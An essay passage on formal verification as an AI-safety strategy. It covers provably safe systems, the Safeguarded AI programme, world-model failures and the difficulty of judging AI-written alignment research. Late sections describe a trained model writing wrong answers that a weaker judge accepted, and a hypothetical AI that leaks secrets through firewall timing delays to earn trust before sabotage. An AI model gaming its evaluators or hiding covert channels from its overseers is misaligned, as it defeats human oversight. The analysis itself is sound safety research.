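|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | No model at all, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Specification | People's impressions of whether outputs seem safe | A complete description of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

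The guarantee can limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out entirely, like the limits that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants. Proponents argue that tests alone can't provide this guarantee because their results only apply to conditions like those tested. For example, a self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but that record would be weaker evidence of its safety if other drivers later learned to drive more aggressively around it.

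Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it supports replacing understanding with proof somewhat less well, because the engineers understood the theory.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can do without such understanding. They propose that powerful AI should run only as code that comes with a proof of its own safety, on hardware that won't run anything else. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not start without a proof that the job was safe. An AI could write both the code and the proof, since no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. People would need to understand only the specification and the program that checks proofs, and one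 existing proof checker is just 300 lines long.

They add that this is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a clever enough adversary may find it. That is correct for a fully specified computer. But a computer with such a proof may still be unsafe once someone connects it to a hospital, because the hospital isn't part of the finite system the proof covers.

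In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing code to meet a specification and proving that it did. AI has since become very good at proofs, as Claude's 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis show. The hardest steps now seem to be deciding what to prove and describing the world accurately enough for the proof to apply to it.

### What became of the British programme

The British research agency ARIA set out to build much of this in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

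In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme moved £18 million from a project to train AI for this work into tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, so it made less sense to pay a special team if ordinary models would soon be able to do the work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely. As of May 2026, the programme's first priority was cybersecurity.

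One proposed demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send messages over the open internet. A good precedent is a project run about a decade ago by the American defence agency DARPA, in which engineers rebuilt a helicopter's software around verified components, including seL4. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of the onboard computer could not reach the rest.

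The new plan is less ambitious about AI as a whole and probably more useful in the next few years. People will still be needed to write and audit the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann writes that as proof becomes automated, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the money goes towards helping people with this work.

### Writing down what counts as harm

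A firewall's specification can be as short as "no message gets through without a valid key." "Never harm anyone" is also short, but a verifier can't check a system against it until someone defines harm.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of harm, many of which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI prescribes a drug that cures an infection but damages the patient's hearing. The patient is better off than with no treatment, but worse off than with another drug that would have cured the infection without the damage. Both comparisons are precise, but someone has to decide which one the specification should use.

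An alternative is to specify something easier to measure that usually goes along with safety. A delivery drone might have to stay at least ten metres from people. But a drone that looks for the fastest permitted delivery may drop a parcel on someone from eleven metres up. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks something well in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system tries hard to satisfy the measure. A specification for a powerful AI may therefore have to be very accurate.

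They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the AI should do, so this difficulty isn't unique to theirs. AI can also help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. And many useful specifications don't mention harm, such as one requiring that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. These are fair replies, but the last one avoids the difficulty by choosing different problems.

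### A pump that is safe in its model

A proof can also fail people when the specification is fine and the world model is wrong. Suppose an insulin pump reads a sensor and decides when to give a dose. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too little glucose can kill. The specification is that glucose must never fall below 4 units. Let *g* be the patient's true glucose and *s* the sensor's reading. The world model makes three assumptions:

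- The reading is never wrong by more than 1, so *g* ≥ *s* − 1.
- One dose lowers glucose by at most 2.
- Nothing else lowers it.

The pump gives a dose only when *s* is at least 8, then waits for the dose to finish working before it can give another. The proof takes one line. If *s* ≥ 8, then *g* ≥ 7, so after the dose *g* ≥ 5, which is safely above 4.

Now the sensor jams at 12 while the patient's true glucose is 9. The pump gives a dose and glucose falls to 7. The reading is still 12, so the pump gives another, then another, and glucose falls to 5 and then to 3. The pump has followed its rule perfectly, and every step of the proof is still valid. The model just didn't include a jammed sensor. (It also left out exercise, which lowers glucose without any insulin.)

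Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model while the system is running. A working sensor's readings vary slightly, so the pump could sound an alarm after ten identical readings in a row. That would catch a jammed sensor but not one that slowly drifts upwards. A second sensor would help with both, but if the two come from the same faulty batch, they may fail together. The pump can't switch itself off whenever it detects a possible fault, because a patient who gets no insulin will be in danger within a day. It needs a safe backup, as a self-driving car does if its main controller fails on a motorway.

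The world model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If that probability is at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A pump that takes a reading every five minutes takes about 105,000 a year. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each reading, the guarantee for a whole year is only about 90%. Someone also has to estimate that one-in-a-million chance, and an engineer who left a jammed sensor out of the model because they never thought of it will leave it out of the estimate too.

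### How much of the world can a model cover?

The insulin pump needs a model of only one sensor and one substance. Andrew Dickson, who has criticised both proposals in detail, thinks the threats that worry people most are far too complicated to model. He compares this with a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that some of its onboard computing was free of design errors, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

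One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that verifies whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body. In 2022, a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise compares the required biology to a thousand years of progress.

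The objection seems right about unknown viruses but is too strong as a general rule. People know that smallpox is dangerous without simulating anyone's body, and a machine could come with a proof that its software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. The objection still applies to a redesigned virus that matches nothing on the list.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify existing ones. This works better for a lock or a computer chip than for a human body, which nobody can redesign. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a doctor who read the three assumptions about the pump might well have asked what happens if the sensor jams.

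Another reply is that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But people may not be able to read the AI's model. Suppose the best model of bridges uses the AI bridge inspector's terms, "slack" and "loaded" joints. The specification is that no bridge may collapse, so someone has to say which combinations of slack and loaded joints count as a collapse. If they get this wrong, the verifier will produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Verification then still requires translating between machine and human concepts, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

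People can keep the model readable by making it less precise. A model for a self-driving car doesn't need to predict what a pedestrian will do if the proof covers everything the pedestrian might do. But if that includes jumping in front of the car at the last moment, it may only be possible to prove the car safe if it never drives.

Even a perfect proof applies only to a design, so people still have to establish that the machine they are using matches it. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to do this. Ammann lists establishing this match among the programme's open problems.

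### Verifying neural networks

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which are hard to verify directly. In one common type, each neuron is either inactive and outputs zero, or active and passes its input on unchanged. A network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote a program that avoids examining most of these combinations, and used it to prove properties of networks of that size designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so every known method can need exponentially more time as networks grow.

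Verification tools have improved a lot since then. By 2022, an annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But the tools only had to show that the classifier's answer stays the same when a picture changes very slightly. Large open language models have around a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many, and people want to know far more about them than whether small changes to the input affect their answers.

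Another difficulty, besides size, is stating exactly what to prove. This is possible for "the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%", but not for "the network recognises every pedestrian", because nobody has a formula that picks out all the pictures with pedestrians in them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole car instead, such as a requirement that it keep a certain distance from other objects. That avoids defining a pedestrian, but the proof must then assume something about how often the network misses pedestrians.

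Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify language models directly, because their inner workings "appear far too messy". They would use networks to discover methods, then have AI rewrite the methods as ordinary code that a verifier can check. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, and ordinary code could run the finished method just as efficiently. Newton's laws are an encouraging example, since people turned a skill at predicting how objects move into a few equations. But much of what a language model does may have no such compact form. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that the rewriting may require an AI as capable as a person.

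A different approach is to leave the neural network unchanged and find a certificate for its behaviour. A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it settles at the bottom, so people can prove that it will stop without calculating its path. A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that behaves like the marble's energy in another system, such as a power grid. If this quantity always falls until the grid returns to normal, the grid is stable. Ammann describes training AI to find such functions for systems that neural networks control, because checking a function is far easier than finding one.

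As with the colouring of the mutilated chessboard, the overseer doesn't need to know how the AI found the function, only to confirm that it always falls. That confirmation is as reliable as the equations that describe the grid, which engineers know well.

### Research on whether AI is safe

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is a much harder case. AI companies increasingly use AI to do this research, so people have to judge the results. Neither proof nor experiment helps them much. A proof would need a formal definition of a trustworthy AI, which nobody has, and the obvious experiment, giving a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm, is too dangerous to run.

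Parts of AI safety research have clear scores. The blog post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) and games in which an auditor looks for a hidden flaw. People can give such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, because anyone can check the score. They still have to decide which scores matter, and whether a method that works today will keep working on a more capable model.

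*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Developers train AI partly on people's approval. If reviewers can't reliably recognise good work, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

An invented example shows how this could make better researchers more dangerous. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. Human researchers make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, so 26 remain after review (8 obvious and 18 subtle). An AI trained on approval makes half as many errors, 10 obvious and 40 subtle, but 37 remain after review (1 obvious and 36 subtle). The AI's work would look much cleaner to the reviewers but contain more uncaught errors.

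Some evidence supports this mechanism. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a weaker judge's approval, and the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is in alignment research, where it would be hardest to detect.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might store a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test might see the name. A person can understand this mistake at once. But later research may rest on concepts that reviewers lack, in which case they could not identify an error even if they looked at it.

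Findings are also hard to combine when they may share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

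Science usually recovers from errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. This risk is smaller while models are weak enough that we could survive their failures, which is a good reason to test methods for judging the research now.

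### Can AI judge safety research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good proposal for safety research. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, a model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

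The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, while researchers judging one another's choices would get an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the models' ranking may depend a lot on luck. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable did little reasoning and could not search the web. Still, models this good at other work should have done better if their skill carried over to this kind of judgement.

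*TASTE* measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, and for many of them it's unclear what result would show whether they worked.

The results are very different when experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight problems in AI research while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast is what one would expect if models improve fastest on tasks with a numerical measure of success.

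### Which tasks have a short specification?

Formal verification can replace a good deal of understanding when people can write a short specification and have good reason to trust the world model. How advanced the AI's reasoning is matters much less.

| Task | Short specification? | What people still have to trust or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a program | Yes: the translation behaves like the original | The description of the processor |
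| Blocking messages without a valid key | Yes | The hardware, and the secrecy of the keys |
| Keeping a power grid stable | Yes | The equations and measurements of the grid |
| Giving insulin safely | Yes | The model of the sensor and the patient |
| Refusing to make dangerous DNA | Only for known sequences | Whether a new sequence is dangerous |
| Giving advice that never harms anyone | No | What counts as harm, and how people will use the advice |
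| Deciding whether a new AI is safe to release | No | Almost everything |

The insulin pump and the power grid show that a short specification isn't enough by itself. In the last two rows, people haven't agreed on what statement to prove, so a better prover would not help much.

A proof about a result also doesn't show what the AI was trying to achieve. Suppose an AI writes a firewall and proves that no message gets through without a valid key. The proof would be the same whether the AI wanted to be helpful or to earn people's trust before sabotaging a later job. The motive doesn't matter for messages without a valid key, because the proof guarantees that the firewall blocks them. But the AI also chose everything the specification didn't mention, such as how long the firewall takes to reject a message. It could vary those delays to pass secrets to someone outside.

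People could add a rule about timing once they had thought of it. But to rule out every such trick at once, they would have to specify the AI's aims instead of the firewall's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule of this kind, that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that verifying that an AI follows it would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs, which nobody has yet.
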